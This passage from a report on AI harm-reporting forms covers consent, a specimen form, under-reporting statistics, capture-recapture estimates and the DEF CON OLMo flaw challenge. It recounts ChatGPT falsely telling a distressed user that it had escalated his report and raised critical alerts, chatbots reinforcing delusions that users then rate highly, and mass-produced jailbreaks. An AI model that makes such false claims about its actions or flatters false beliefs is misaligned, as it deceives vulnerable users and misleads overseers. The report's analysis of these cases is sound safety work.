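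Google and Mistral already tell users that a report gives the company access to their content. A form should ask separately for permission to read a conversation and permission to train a model on it. A person who reports that a chatbot reinforced their delusions may be glad for a reviewer to read the whole conversation but object strongly to its use as training data. A provider that wants to use the fault in training can often write a new example that shows the same mistake without the user's details.

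The user also needs to know how long the provider will keep the report, and whether deleting the chat also deletes the reported copy. The provider can delete the conversation when it closes the case and keep the category, date and model version for much longer, so that it can still look for patterns. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports. It also replaces reporters' identities with one-way codes and scans free text for personal information, and a provider could do both.

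### Model version, access route and contact details

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user is, since laws differ by location. Most forms collect only the model's name. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people may use it on Anthropic's website, through the API or inside products such as the code editor Cursor.

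The provider's own app can fill in all of this automatically. It should save the version when the model produces the answer, not when the user reports it. A deployer's app can also add the API request number. People using a public web form often won't know the version, so the form needs an "I don't know" option to keep them from guessing.

Contact details make follow-up possible but deter people who want to stay anonymous. FLARE-AI required them at first, then made them optional after the consultations and explained why they help. A provider's form should also make them optional and explain their use, and should remind signed-in users that the provider can link the report to their account.

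### Acknowledgement and the Brooks case

Acknowledging a report may determine whether the person reports again. One reason people gave Ofcom for taking no action over harmful material was that they did not think it would make a difference. An automatic receipt with a case number takes almost no effort to send. Personal replies take staff time, and a provider that can't send them is better off not promising them.

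A false acknowledgement of a report is worse than none. Allan Brooks, a Canadian user, received one in 2025, after ChatGPT had encouraged his belief for nearly a month that the fate of the world was in his hands. When he realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that the matter had to be reported to OpenAI. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), which analysed more than a million words of Brooks's transcripts with his permission, reports that ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation internally for review. When Brooks doubted this, it claimed that his distress had automatically triggered a critical alert and that it had also raised one manually. Hours later he asked for the status of the report, and ChatGPT told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a high-severity incident.

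None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could neither request a human review nor see whether automatic systems had flagged a conversation. Another distressed user Adler describes, who has since died, believed he was sending messages to OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT.

Many people will complain to the chatbot itself because it is already open and it replies. A chatbot should say it has filed a report only when the provider's reporting system has returned a case number. The provider can either have the chatbot explain that it cannot file reports and display the form, or give it a function that fills in a draft for the user to check and send. In both cases, the receipt should come from the reporting software, not the model. Adler recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. Those tests should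 include long, emotional conversations like Brooks's as well as single questions at the start of a chat.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about a "deeply troubling experience" and offered the transcripts. He received an automated screening message, then instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it stored. When he objected, OpenAI replied that chatbots can make things up and suggested using the thumbs-down button. He wrote a third time with files of excerpts, and OpenAI again did not engage with the details. His emails contained everything a reviewer needed, but somebody had to recognise how serious they were. A form with an early question about whether anyone had been harmed would have given the support system a simple way to separate his message from questions about account settings.

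### Reports that are illegal or dangerous to pass on

Sending child sexual abuse material as evidence could be a crime even if the reporter means well, so it is an exception to most advice, which is to send as much evidence as possible. Child safety experts consulted by Longpre and colleagues recommended splitting the report. The evidence would go to an authorised body, such as NCMEC in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, and the AI report would contain only the model's name and the fact that it produced such material. Some experts wanted to remove the text box from these reports because even a detailed description might be unlawful.

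People may file the same image under "sexual content", "harm to children" or "human rights", so the experts wanted the warning to appear under all three. Developers also asked for a final check where the reporter confirms that no such material is attached. In the provider's own app, the safest report is usually a reference to the conversation, which a specially authorised team can open. The user shouldn't take a screenshot or download the image.

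Some legal text is also dangerous to circulate. If a model gives workable instructions for a nerve agent, an ordinary ticket system may copy them to support contractors and quote them back in an automatic email. When a user selects a category for weapons or serious cyberattacks, the form should hide the text from general staff and send a reference to a small specialist team. FLARE-AI allows a report to be sent to many organisations at once, but somebody should check the contents of this kind of report first. Longpre and colleagues themselves warn that attackers could target a central collection of unfixed flaws.

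### A specimen form

The form below is for ordinary users of a provider's own app. They can open it from a visible button under each answer or from a question that appears after a thumbs-down. Users usually have to make four choices. The form leaves out the technical cause, which users can't know, and the severity of the harm to society, which staff can judge better from many reports. Researchers can supply steps for reproducing a fault on a separate form.

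| Field | How the user completes it | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does this involve sexual material showing a child? | Yes or no. "Yes" opens special instructions and turns off attachments. | Prevents the user from copying illegal material before reaching a warning. |
| What was wrong? | One choice: dangerous advice; encouraged self-harm or a delusion; help with a weapon, cyberattack or other crime; abuse or threats; private information; illegal content; something else. | Routes the report and lets staff count similar ones. Weapons and cyberattacks go to a restricted team. |
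| Has anyone been hurt, or is anyone in danger now? | Yes, no or not sure. "Yes" also shows emergency contacts. | Separates urgent cases from faults that someone noticed in time. |
| What happened? | Optional text, with a request to leave out names. | Captures harm outside the chat and problems missing from the list. |
| What may we read? | This answer and its question; earlier messages too; or the whole conversation. | Gives staff the context while letting the user protect the rest. |
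| Model, version, settings, access route and time | Nothing to do. The app fills these in and displays them. | Lets staff test the model that gave the answer. |
| Country | Optional. | Staff need it when the user believes that the content is illegal. |
| May we contact you? | Optional, with a choice of email or in-app messages. | Allows follow-up questions without excluding people who refuse them. |
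| May we use this conversation for training? | Optional box, unticked. | Keeps consent to training separate from the report. |
| Receipt | Case number, deletion date for the conversation and a plain account of what happens next. | Gives the user proof that the report exists and a way to add to it. |

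## How much harm goes unreported

Even a well-designed form collects reports only from people who open it. The reporting rate depends on how many people notice a harm, judge it worth reporting, find a way to report it, and then fill in and send the report.

### From harmful output to report

Providers can't easily separate noticing from judging, because a user who stops at either step does nothing the provider could see. The following example therefore combines the two steps as "recognise", and its percentages are invented. Suppose a model produces 1,000,000 harmful outputs in a year. Users recognise 30% of them as something to report, half of those users find the form, and 5% of those who find it send a report. The provider can then expect 1,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 7,500 reports, a reporting rate of 0.75%.

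Now suppose an update makes the model produce ten times as many harmful outputs, but these are subtler and users recognise only 3% of them. The provider again gets 7,500 reports. If the provider instead only makes the reporting button easier to find, reports rise by 60% although the model is no worse.

| Situation | Harmful outputs | Recognise | Find | File | Reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
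| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 7,500 |
| Ten times the harm, harder to recognise | 10,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 7,500 |
| Same harm, button easier to find | 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 12,000 |

An average reporting rate also hides differences between kinds of harm. If users report 5% of 100,000 abusive answers and 0.1% of 900,000 answers that encourage a delusion, the provider receives 5,000 reports of abuse and 900 about delusions. Abuse then makes up 85% of the reports but only 10% of the harmful answers, so a provider that set its priorities by counting reports would give abuse far too much weight.

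### What people do after meeting harmful content

Surveys of children provide some of the best recent evidence from online platforms. *Understanding & improving how children report online harm* (2025), a survey by the British online safety organisation Internet Matters, found that 71% of children said they had experienced something reportable on an app or platform, such as trolling or hate speech. Only 36% had reported it. Children were reluctant to report even serious incidents.

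Ofcom's figure is much lower. *From apps to AI search* reports that seven in ten children aged 11 to 17 had seen or heard harmful content in the previous four weeks. Of those, 64% had done something about it, but only 11% had reported it, while 15% had pressed a "dislike" button, 10% had blocked the person who posted the content and 10% had told an adult. Part of the gap between 36% and 11% probably comes from the questions, since Ofcom asked about the last four weeks and Internet Matters counted children who had ever reported harm.

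Both figures probably overstate the share of harmful content that gets reported, because they count children rather than items. A girl who sees 20 harmful posts and reports one counts as having reported, though she reported only 5% of them.

Almost half of the children (47%) ignored the content or scrolled past it, according to the Lisbon Council's *Children aged 11-17 Response to Exposure to Harmful Content*, which charts Ofcom's data. This group overlaps with the 64% who acted, presumably because a child who has seen several harmful posts may ignore one and block the sender of another.

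Some people who know how to report still doubt that it is worth the trouble, and children's experience gives them some reason to. *Children's online experiences research report* (2026) draws on a survey that Ofcom ran in March and April 2025 and again late that year, before and after new child safety duties took effect in July. Between the two waves, the share of reports that platforms said they would look into rose from 13% to 27%, and the share that had led to nothing yet fell from 26% to 14%. But platforms deleted the reported content significantly less often in the second wave, according to the Lisbon Council's *Outcomes of reporting harmful content among 11-17 year olds*. Children may have reported different things in that wave, so the drop in deletions doesn't prove that platforms became less willing to act. Even so, a child who reports a post and then sees it still there may not report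 the next one.

Platforms' removal figures don't show how often users report the harmful content they see, because software can remove a post before anyone has had a chance to report it. User reports led to nearly 5% of the 85.8 million removals TikTok made in the last quarter of 2021, and to about 6.6% of Instagram's 43.8 million, according to Research Live's *One in six young people flag harmful content online*. The figures do suggest that a platform relying on user reports alone would have missed most of what it removed.

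### Feedback in chat products

Chatbot providers publish very little about how often users report harmful answers. Studies of ordinary feedback, most of it about unhelpful answers, give some idea of how rarely people use feedback buttons.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a programming assistant that Google's developers use at work. It sampled 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests over nine weeks in spring 2025. They produced about 36,000 turns in 6,300 conversations. They rated about 200 turns, or 0.6%, and 2% of conversations contained a rating. They complained far more often in their follow-up messages. A language model used to classify the sentiment of those messages labeled about 7% of turns negative and about 1% positive.

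The sentiment labels agreed with human judgement in 75% of the cases the researchers checked, so they are useful for finding conversations to review but too inaccurate for an exact count. The researchers also had to correct for pasted error messages, which the software tended to mislabel as anger. More importantly, the labels can miss harm that the user doesn't recognise. An annoyed programmer usually knows that the code has failed, but someone who has just received dangerous medical advice in a reassuring tone may well thank the model.

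In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a dataset of about 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations. Only 38,992 of them, just under 4%, contained written feedback, and much of it was as brief as "wrong". The researchers also interviewed 16 people about what they do when a conversation goes badly. Many rephrased the question, while others started a new chat, switched to a different chatbot, or accepted a poor answer and fixed it themselves.

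The researchers attribute poor feedback to four barriers:

- Common ground: the model drifts away from the user's goal, and the user gives up on the conversation.
- Verifiability: checking an answer takes effort, so people settle for a quick look.
- Communication: users know that something is wrong but can't put it into words.
- Informativeness: users say too little for the model to correct itself.

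In a second study, 20 people did tasks with ordinary ChatGPT and with a version that had six feedback aids, and gave more and better feedback with the aids. In both studies, though, feedback mostly meant telling the model how to do the task better, and people have much more reason to do that than to report a fault to the company. The findings about giving up are more relevant to reporting. Unlike someone who dislikes a post on a platform, a chatbot user can get a new answer in seconds, and then has little reason to report the old one.

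### How many bad messages BlenderBot 3 users flagged

The data on Meta's BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot released in August 2022, unusually include both users' flags and an independent check of the messages they did not flag. The chatbot is far weaker than current models, so its error rates are only of historical interest, but its users' behaviour is still informative. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analyses about 2.76 million messages that BlenderBot 3 sent to American adults in its first three and a half months. Users could press thumbs up or thumbs down, and choose a reason after a thumbs-down.

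In one research demonstration, 31% of users gave at least one rating with the buttons, and 19% of conversations included at least one rating. These rates are probably much higher than an ordinary product would get, because visitors may feel that they are there to test the demonstration.

Users flagged 0.10% of the messages as inappropriate. The researchers paid online workers to judge a sample, with three workers voting on each message, and the workers rated 1.1% as inappropriate. The workers also found nothing wrong with nearly half of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate. Together, these figures suggest that users flagged about 5% of the inappropriate messages, not counting any they flagged for a different reason.

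A similar calculation is possible for bad messages of every kind, including nonsense and changes of subject. The researchers give the number of messages that users liked, flagged or left unrated, and the share of each group that the workers judged good. These figures imply about 495,000 bad messages, of which users flagged about 29,000, or roughly 6%, even though the product seems to have been unusually good at getting feedback.

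The clearest evidence that user flags miss harm comes from Xu and colleagues, who found that users flagged messages as inappropriate at almost the same rate in adversarial conversations as in others, even though inappropriate messages from the bot were four times as common. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which usually meant that the user was being offensive or trying to provoke the bot. Paid workers judged 2.4% of the bot's messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 0.59% in the others, while users flagged 0.104% and 0.099% of messages. People who have provoked a bot into saying something offensive presumably have little wish to report it.

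Small samples are another problem with flag rates. The launch paper, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), reports that users flagged 0.04% of the smaller version's messages as rude or inappropriate and 0.16% of the larger version's. Those percentages amount to about six and 15 messages, collected at different times, so they are weak evidence that the larger version was four times as rude.

### Harms that users do not notice, or like

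People can report only the harms they recognise, and some harms they almost never recognise. One interviewee in *Feedback by Design* said that a chatbot would make up one or two papers out of five, which he knew because he had checked. Others admitted copying answers without checking them when they were short of time. Bias can be invisible even to a careful user. If a chatbot suggests lower salaries to women than to men with the same qualifications, a woman preparing for an interview sees one plausible figure and has nothing to compare it with.

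In other cases, users like the harmful answer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations on Claude.ai that might leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that were not really their own. They studied three kinds of risk:

- Reality distortion, where the model may give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is persecuting them.
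- Value judgement distortion, where the user leaves moral judgements to the model, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion, where the user leaves personal decisions to the model, such as what to write when ending a relationship.

The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude found a severe risk of reality distortion in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 with a severe risk.

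The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and most of these users went on believing them. Users gave below-average ratings when the transcript showed that they had acted on the model's advice or judgement against their own values. In many of those transcripts, users expressed regret, for example after sending a message Claude wrote and then feeling that it did not sound like them.

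Despite their number, the ratings are limited evidence because users chose whether to rate their conversations, the researchers treated each rating as applying to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Claude also assigned the severity labels, though more than 95% were within one level of a human's. Still, the ratings would probably have been lower if most users had found these conversations unpleasant.

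A provider doesn't learn of a harm when reports are missing, but a thumbs-up on a harmful answer may also mislead it into thinking the answer was good. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot on the heart symbols that users add to its answers. The paper calls these hearts "inherently sparse" but associates them with continued use of the product. A man whose chatbot agrees that his neighbours are spying on him might add a heart and come back every night, and the chatbot would then score well on both hearts and continued use despite the harm.

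Some of these users eventually report, as Allan Brooks did once he realised what had happened. Providers should accept reports about old conversations, and reports from relatives, who may notice the change before the user does. These reports will arrive long after the conversations, so a low count in the first weeks after a release is weak evidence that delusions are rare.

### Who reports

Even if a provider knew its average reporting rate, it would still need to know whose harm goes unreported. Age clearly matters, but the evidence doesn't show by how much for chatbots. Ofcom asked children about harmful online content in general, so their answers don't show whether a teenager would report a chatbot's answer. Her willingness to report could differ because a post usually comes from another person, whom she may want punished, while a chatbot may be answering a question she is embarrassed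 to have asked.

Experience with AI probably also affects whether people report harm. *Feedback by Design* included five people with little experience of using chatbots for complex tasks, among them schoolteachers, retired people and domestic workers. All of them tended to give up when a conversation went badly, and some did not know that they could give feedback. Five people are too few to estimate a percentage, but the finding is worrying because these participants used chatbots for medical help, among other things. Inexperienced users may also be less able to recognise a wrong answer about medicine.

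There is even less evidence on language. Xu and colleagues' data came from adults in the United States, Nam and colleagues studied one company's developers, and the children's surveys were British. People who have to use a form in their second language probably file fewer reports, particularly since even experienced users told Sharma, Zhang and colleagues that they struggled to explain what was wrong with an answer.

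When speakers of one language are less likely to report harmful answers, that language can appear safer than another even if its rate of harm is higher. Suppose a provider receives 500 reports from 10 million English conversations and two from 100,000 Swahili conversations, or 50 reports per million in English and 20 in Swahili. If Swahili speakers are only a fifth as likely as English speakers to report a harmful answer, the true rate of harm in Swahili is twice the English rate. With only two Swahili reports, chance could also account for much of the difference in report rates, so the provider would need to review Swahili conversations directly.

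The mix of people who give feedback also changes over time. Among the rated Claude conversations, the share with a moderate or severe risk of distortion rose during 2025, particularly from about June. Sharma, McCain and colleagues could not tell why. The model may have become worse in this respect, or users may have grown more willing to confide in it. They also suggest that as models improve, fewer people send feedback about simple failures, so other problems make up a larger share of the feedback.

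### Surveys and random review

A provider can estimate what its reports miss by surveying people who did not report. Surveys can reach users who never found the report button and non-users who were affected, and can cover what happened after the conversation. But people forget, and they can't describe a harm they never noticed. The results also depend on how the questions are written. Ofcom discarded a whole wave of its Online Experiences Tracker because errors in the questionnaire had affected its measures of how often people encountered harmful content, according to its *Technical Report Wave 4*. Surveys are also poor at finding rare harms. If one user in 100,000 has received a certain dangerous answer, a survey of 2,000 users will almost certainly miss it.

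Another method is to draw conversations at random and have trained reviewers judge them, whether or not anyone complained. Suppose reviewers find harmful outputs in 20 of 10,000 conversations, or 0.2%. If the model had 500 million conversations that year, and each harmful conversation contained one harmful output, the estimate would be 1 million harmful outputs. With 7,500 valid reports over the same period, the reporting rate would be 0.75%. Because the estimate rests on only 20 cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 600,000 and 1.5 million, and the reporting rate between about 0.5% and 1.2%.

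Random review can find harmful outputs that users like, if the reviewers recognise the harm. It costs money and involves reading the conversations of people who didn't ask for a review, so a provider may prefer to have software do most of the reading. *Who's in Charge?* used a cheap classifier to remove clearly irrelevant conversations and a stronger model to judge the rest. The classifier kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem. A provider using such a filter should have people check a sample of the discarded conversations, because otherwise its count will leave out any harm the filter misses.

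If a random sample of 10,000 conversations contains no harmful outputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. This is the 95% upper limit, which statisticians estimate by dividing three by the sample size. At that rate, 500 million conversations would contain about 150,000 harmful outputs.

### Capture-recapture

A provider with two separate lists of harmful outputs can estimate how many are on neither, using a method ecologists developed for counting animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch some more. If 3% of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 3% of all the fish.

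Suppose users' reports reveal 400 harmful outputs in a month, the provider's own review reveals 600, and 12 are on both lists. The review found 12 of the 400 outputs that users had reported, or 3%. If it was equally good at finding the unreported ones, then its 600 finds are also 3% of the total, which must be 600 / 0.03 = 20,000. The general formula multiplies the two lists and divides by the overlap:

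400 × 600 / 12 = 20,000

Together the lists contain 988 different outputs, counting the 12 on both only once. Both methods would therefore have missed about 19,000 harmful outputs, and the reporting rate would be 400 / 20,000, or 2%. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With an expected overlap of 12, the actual count might easily have been eight or 16, which would give a total of 30,000 or 15,000 harmful outputs.

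The method also depends on rules that a provider can easily break. The lists have to cover the same period and use the same definition of harm. Each entry has to be one output, since a list of outputs can't be matched against a list of underlying faults. The reviewers must work without seeing the reports. If they open a conversation because a user complained about it, the overlap grows and the estimate comes out too low.

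The hardest condition to meet is that an output's chance of being on one list must not depend on whether it is on the other. In practice, both users and reviewers are better at spotting obvious cases. Suppose there are 20,000 harmful outputs, of which 2,000 are obvious and 18,000 are subtle. Users report 300 obvious outputs and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers find 400 and 200. The lists are as long as before, but now about 60 of the obvious outputs and one of the subtle ones should be on both. The formula gives 400 × 600 / 61, or about 3,900, less than a fifth of the true number. The provider would conclude that users report about 10% of harmful outputs when they actually report 2%.

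Separate estimates for obvious and subtle harms, or for each category on the form, can be more accurate. But the numbers in each group soon become small, and no grouping can account for harms that neither users nor reviewers recognise.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens when users and reviewers find fewer of the same cases than they would by chance. For example, users may mostly report what happened after the conversation, while reviewers mostly find delusions that users were happy with.

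A truly random review with reliable reviewers avoids this problem, because every harmful output has the same chance of selection whether or not a user reported it. But a provider with such a review can estimate the total by scaling up its result, and hardly needs capture-recapture. Capture-recapture is most useful when the second list comes from a classifier that searches for suspicious conversations, but that is also when both lists are most likely to contain the same obvious cases. The estimate is then a probable minimum, unless there is reason to think that user reports and the classifier pick up different things.

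The method doesn't work for very rare harms. Suppose a model gives five people seriously useful help with a weapon in a year, and each case has a 2% chance of being reported and a 3% chance of being found by the review. The expected overlap is 5 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.003, so the actual overlap will almost certainly be zero, and the formula would require dividing by zero. A standard correction adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, so it always gives an answer. But if users had reported three cases and reviewers had found four others, it would give 4 × 5 / 1 − 1 = 19, whether the real total was 20 or 2,000. The provider could conclude only that there were at least seven cases.

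## Sorting reports: noise, duplicates and abuse

People report only a small share of the harmful outputs they see, but a popular chatbot has so many users that its provider may still receive thousands of reports. Staff then have to find the few reports that describe real danger among complaints about wrong dates, slow replies and refusals to tell jokes.

### What users complain about

Providers publish very little about the mix of reports they receive, so the nearest substitute is users' public posts and comments. For *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments from Reddit about seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used a language model to identify each problem and assign it to one of seven categories from NIST, the US standards body. On 200 entries the researchers had coded themselves, the model chose the right category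 87% of the time.

Reliability problems, such as invented facts and inconsistent answers, were the most frequent for every chatbot and averaged 61.3% across the seven. Safety problems made up 6.39% of all the problems users mentioned, and they varied. One user said ChatGPT recommended that he switch off a browser security protection across a whole website, without mentioning the danger. Another was grieving because an update had changed a chatbot's personality. The category names can also mislead. Claude had an unusually large share of problems under "Secure and Resilient", but many concerned unstable service, not attacks.

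Reddit posts are only a proxy for filed reports. Li and colleagues collected top-ranking posts, which favours failures that other users found funny or infuriating. They also counted mentions, so a long thread about one bad answer could count many times. Reddit is public, and someone whose chatbot encouraged their suicidal thoughts may prefer to tell the company privately or tell nobody. A form that asks about harm would also put off many people whose only complaint is a wrong date. The study is reasonable evidence that users discuss everyday failures far more often than dangerous ones, but a provider shouldn't expect the same percentages in its own report queue.

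### Kinds of noise

Noise means reports that are mistaken, out of scope, duplicated, empty or malicious. The kinds need different treatment:

| Kind | Example | What staff can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistake | A user reports a correct medicine dose because an old leaflet gives another. | Check the facts and explain the answer. |
| Disagreement | A user calls a fair summary of an election biased. | Close the report, but count such reports by topic. |
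| Out of scope | A user complains about a bill. | Pass it to the right team. |
| Duplicate | Forty people report the same shared conversation. | Link the reports to one case and keep the count. |
| Staged output | A user tells the model to write a threat, then crops out the instruction. | Read the whole conversation. |
| Coordinated false reports | Members of a group report every answer that mentions a rival group. | Test the claim, then compare wording, timing and accounts. |

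Duplicates can take up a large part of a queue. According to Social Media Today, TikTok received 56,549 user reports of illegal hate speech about 30,128 different items in the second half of 2025. About 47% of the reports therefore concerned an item that someone had already reported. A reviewer learns little from reading the same complaint again, but the number of people who sent it may be useful later.

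Staged outputs, which users provoke deliberately, need some care because the user may have found a real weakness. Staff can close a report of a trick that gets a model to write a rude poem, but if the same trick gets it to write working instructions for a nerve agent, the user has found a jailbreak, regardless of why they tried it.

### What platforms do with notices

Since July 2025, large platforms in the EU have had to publish their DSA figures in a common format. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a Danish government study, compares the first set of figures, for eight social networks from July to December 2025. Users reported more than 400,000 items a month as illegal. For every 100 items reported, Facebook took 9 moderation actions, Pinterest 17, Instagram 19, YouTube 53 and X 64.

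Trusted flaggers are organisations with expertise in illegal content, approved by a national authority, whose notices platforms must handle first. They sent the eight networks about 795 notices a month, up from about 240 in the first half of the year. Pinterest took 96 actions per 100 items they flagged, far more than for ordinary users. TikTok took 62, Instagram took 15 (slightly fewer than for ordinary users), and Facebook took 3.

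Facebook's figure of three actions per 100 items may partly reflect how platforms count. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) lists 1,116 actions that Facebook reported taking on trusted flaggers' notices in those six months. At that rate, the flaggers must have listed about 37,000 items, yet by the Danish study's count they sent Facebook only about 2,200 notices. Many of these notices concerned fraud. If a flagger lists 40 adverts by one swindler and Facebook suspends the swindler's account, it might record one action for all 40. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that Facebook ignored 97% of what trusted flaggers sent.

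The figures have a more basic problem. Platforms also send a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database, and those records ought to match the totals in their own reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for actions that followed notices from ordinary users:

| Platform | Actions in the EU database | Actions in the platform's report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 186,213 | 155,213 |
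| Snapchat | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| X | none | 388,095 |
| YouTube | 210,933 | 418,761 |

Snapchat's two figures differ by a factor of almost 600. Its monthly count of user reports about the sexual exploitation and abuse of minors also fell from 50,000 to about 100, which the Danish study attributes to a new way of reporting the figures. Anyone who compares platforms, or one platform over time, needs to know what each figure includes.

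Some trusted flaggers get much better results than average. Point de Contact, a French one, received 122,317 reports in 2025 and classified 45,086 items as illegal, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact publishes 2025 transparency report*. It sent 29,640 notifications, and 28,800 items, or 97%, were removed (Better Internet for Kids, *Point de Contact transparency report 2025*). Much of this success must come from sorting, since its staff checked the public's reports before passing any on. The removal rate was 99.88% for child protection cases but only 64% for intimate images shared without consent, where it can be hard to tell from the picture whether the person agreed.

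Platforms also differ in how they receive notices. The French association e-Enfance (2026), another trusted flagger, ranks services on six levels and puts Meta, TikTok, Discord and eBay on the top level because they have a dedicated portal where flaggers can track their notices. Judging by Facebook's figures, a platform can have a good portal and still act on a small share of notices.

Handling times are just as difficult to compare. TikTok gave a median of 3.05 hours for acting on the hate speech reports, and it reviewed 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours. TikTok (2025) said it had cut its median response time for trusted flaggers by 20 hours in the first half of 2025. But it received only 82 reports from them in that period, and a few slow cases can shift the median of so small a sample.

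OpenAI will have to publish DSA reports now that the European Commission has designated ChatGPT. But the Commission lists the number of notices among the figures that hosting providers must report, so it is uncertain whether OpenAI must count notices about ordinary chatbot answers.

### Why "no action" does not mean "false report"

Hotlines for child sexual abuse material have some of the longest records of how accurate the public's reports are. At the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, trained analysts assess every report against UK law. In 2025 they assessed 153,485 reports from outside sources, including the public, the police and technology companies, and acted on 15% of them, according to the IWF's *Where Our Reports Come From*. The share rises to 25% if it includes reports that correctly identified criminal material someone else had already reported.

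The share of the public's reports that were correct, including duplicates, was 26% in 2022 and 34% in 2023, according to IWF's *Reports analysis*. It was 27% in 2024, when the public sent 154,295 reports, according to the following year's edition of IWF's *Where our reports come from*. It had also dropped during 2020, from 35% in January to 26% in September, as lockdowns brought in more reports (Police Professional's *IWF has record month as reports of child sexual abuse surge*).

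These percentages understate how often people were right to be worried. The site may have deleted the image before an analyst opened the link, or the material may be behind a page that IWF analysts aren't allowed to enter. Many people report adult pornography in which the performers are dressed and described as much younger than they are. These people misjudged the performers' ages, but what they saw was meant to look like abuse. IWF's analysts also value reports they can't act on, because a surge of complaints about one website can show them that a form of offending is spreading.

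In 2025 IWF acted on almost all of the 287,273 reports that came from its own searches. That rate isn't a fair standard for reports from the public, because IWF analysts generally create a report only after they have found the material.

A chatbot provider may take no visible action on a valid report because staff already know about the fault, have no quick way to fix it, or can't make the model repeat it. If the provider records only "action" or "no action", it can't distinguish these reports from mistaken ones. Action doesn't prove that a report was valid either, since an overcautious reviewer may remove something harmless. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 reports, of which 150 reveal new faults, 100 correctly describe known ones, 450 are mistaken or out of scope, and 300 contain too little information to judge. Its precision, the share of reports that prove valid, could be 15% (new faults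 only), 25% (all valid reports) or 36% (valid reports among those that staff could judge). The provider should state which definition it uses and record the undecided reports separately.

### Malicious reports

One person sent IWF 8,300 false reports between June and late November 2019, according to its *Thousands of images and videos of child sexual abuse* (2019). At five minutes each, reviewing them would have taken one analyst about 17 working weeks.

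Copyright notices attract abuse because a successful notice gets content removed. People have used them to take down criticism, and a trader can use one against a competitor's product page. Copyright makes up a large part of the illegal-content reports that YouTube and LinkedIn receive, according to the Danish study, though this doesn't show how many were abusive.

People who file false reports have much less to gain from targeting an ordinary chatbot answer, because nobody else can see it and removing it hurts no one. Shared conversations and custom GPTs are more tempting targets because they are public. A campaign group might also report every answer on some subject, hoping the provider will train the model to avoid that subject. This could work if the provider trained on reports without checking them.

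Honest reports that arrive in a burst are easy to mistake for a malicious campaign. After a newspaper article about a bad answer, 500 people may try the same question and send nearly identical, accurate reports on the same day. Staff should therefore check whether the model gives that answer before they investigate the senders.

Anthropic's rule on manifestly unfounded notices resembles Article 23 of the DSA, which requires online platforms to warn people who often submit such notices and then temporarily suspend processing of their notices. Platforms seem to find this difficult. The consultancy KPMG compared the independent audits that the DSA requires and found that content moderation duties drew the most negative opinions. It singled out protection against misuse, trusted flaggers and complaint handling.

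### The DEF CON exercise in 2024

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few detailed accounts of judging AI flaw reports. It describes a challenge at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2024, in which attendees looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over two days, 495 people prepared 200 reports. A panel judged whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted OLMo's documentation. The panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

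McGregor and colleagues do not say how many reports the panel accepted. The smallest regular award was $50, so $7,400 could have covered at most 148 reports, and the number must have been lower because several awards were $500 or more. They don't give the panel's hours either, but they compare judging each report to a small peer review. To save time, the panel made quick checks first and gave a full review only to reports that passed. It sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the participant had shown a single example of a known type of failure instead of a systematic flaw.

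Rewards changed what people sent. On the first day, the panel introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts to keep participants motivated, alongside $500 awards for systematic flaws. People could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the panel stopped paying for single prompts at the end of the day. This frustrated a security engineer who had been relying on the small awards, but after talking to the panel he produced systematic evidence and earned $2,350 in total.

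While carefully reviewing the reports, the panel also found that it had connected OLMo's safety filter more permissively than expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted the model again with an instruction to refuse, but this did not guarantee a refusal. Separately, a participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, and the panel changed the documentation to rule out that use.

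The panel's standard of evidence would be far too demanding for ordinary users. The woman who reported the descaler advice had one answer from the model and some knowledge of chlorine, but neither the time nor the tools to show how often the model made the mistake. For reports like hers, the provider has to do that testing. The provider also needs wider expertise than the panel did. Judging hackers' reports required legal experts and someone to check whether a chemical formula was dangerous, and McGregor and colleagues expect reports from a broader public to be more varied.

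### Triage step by step

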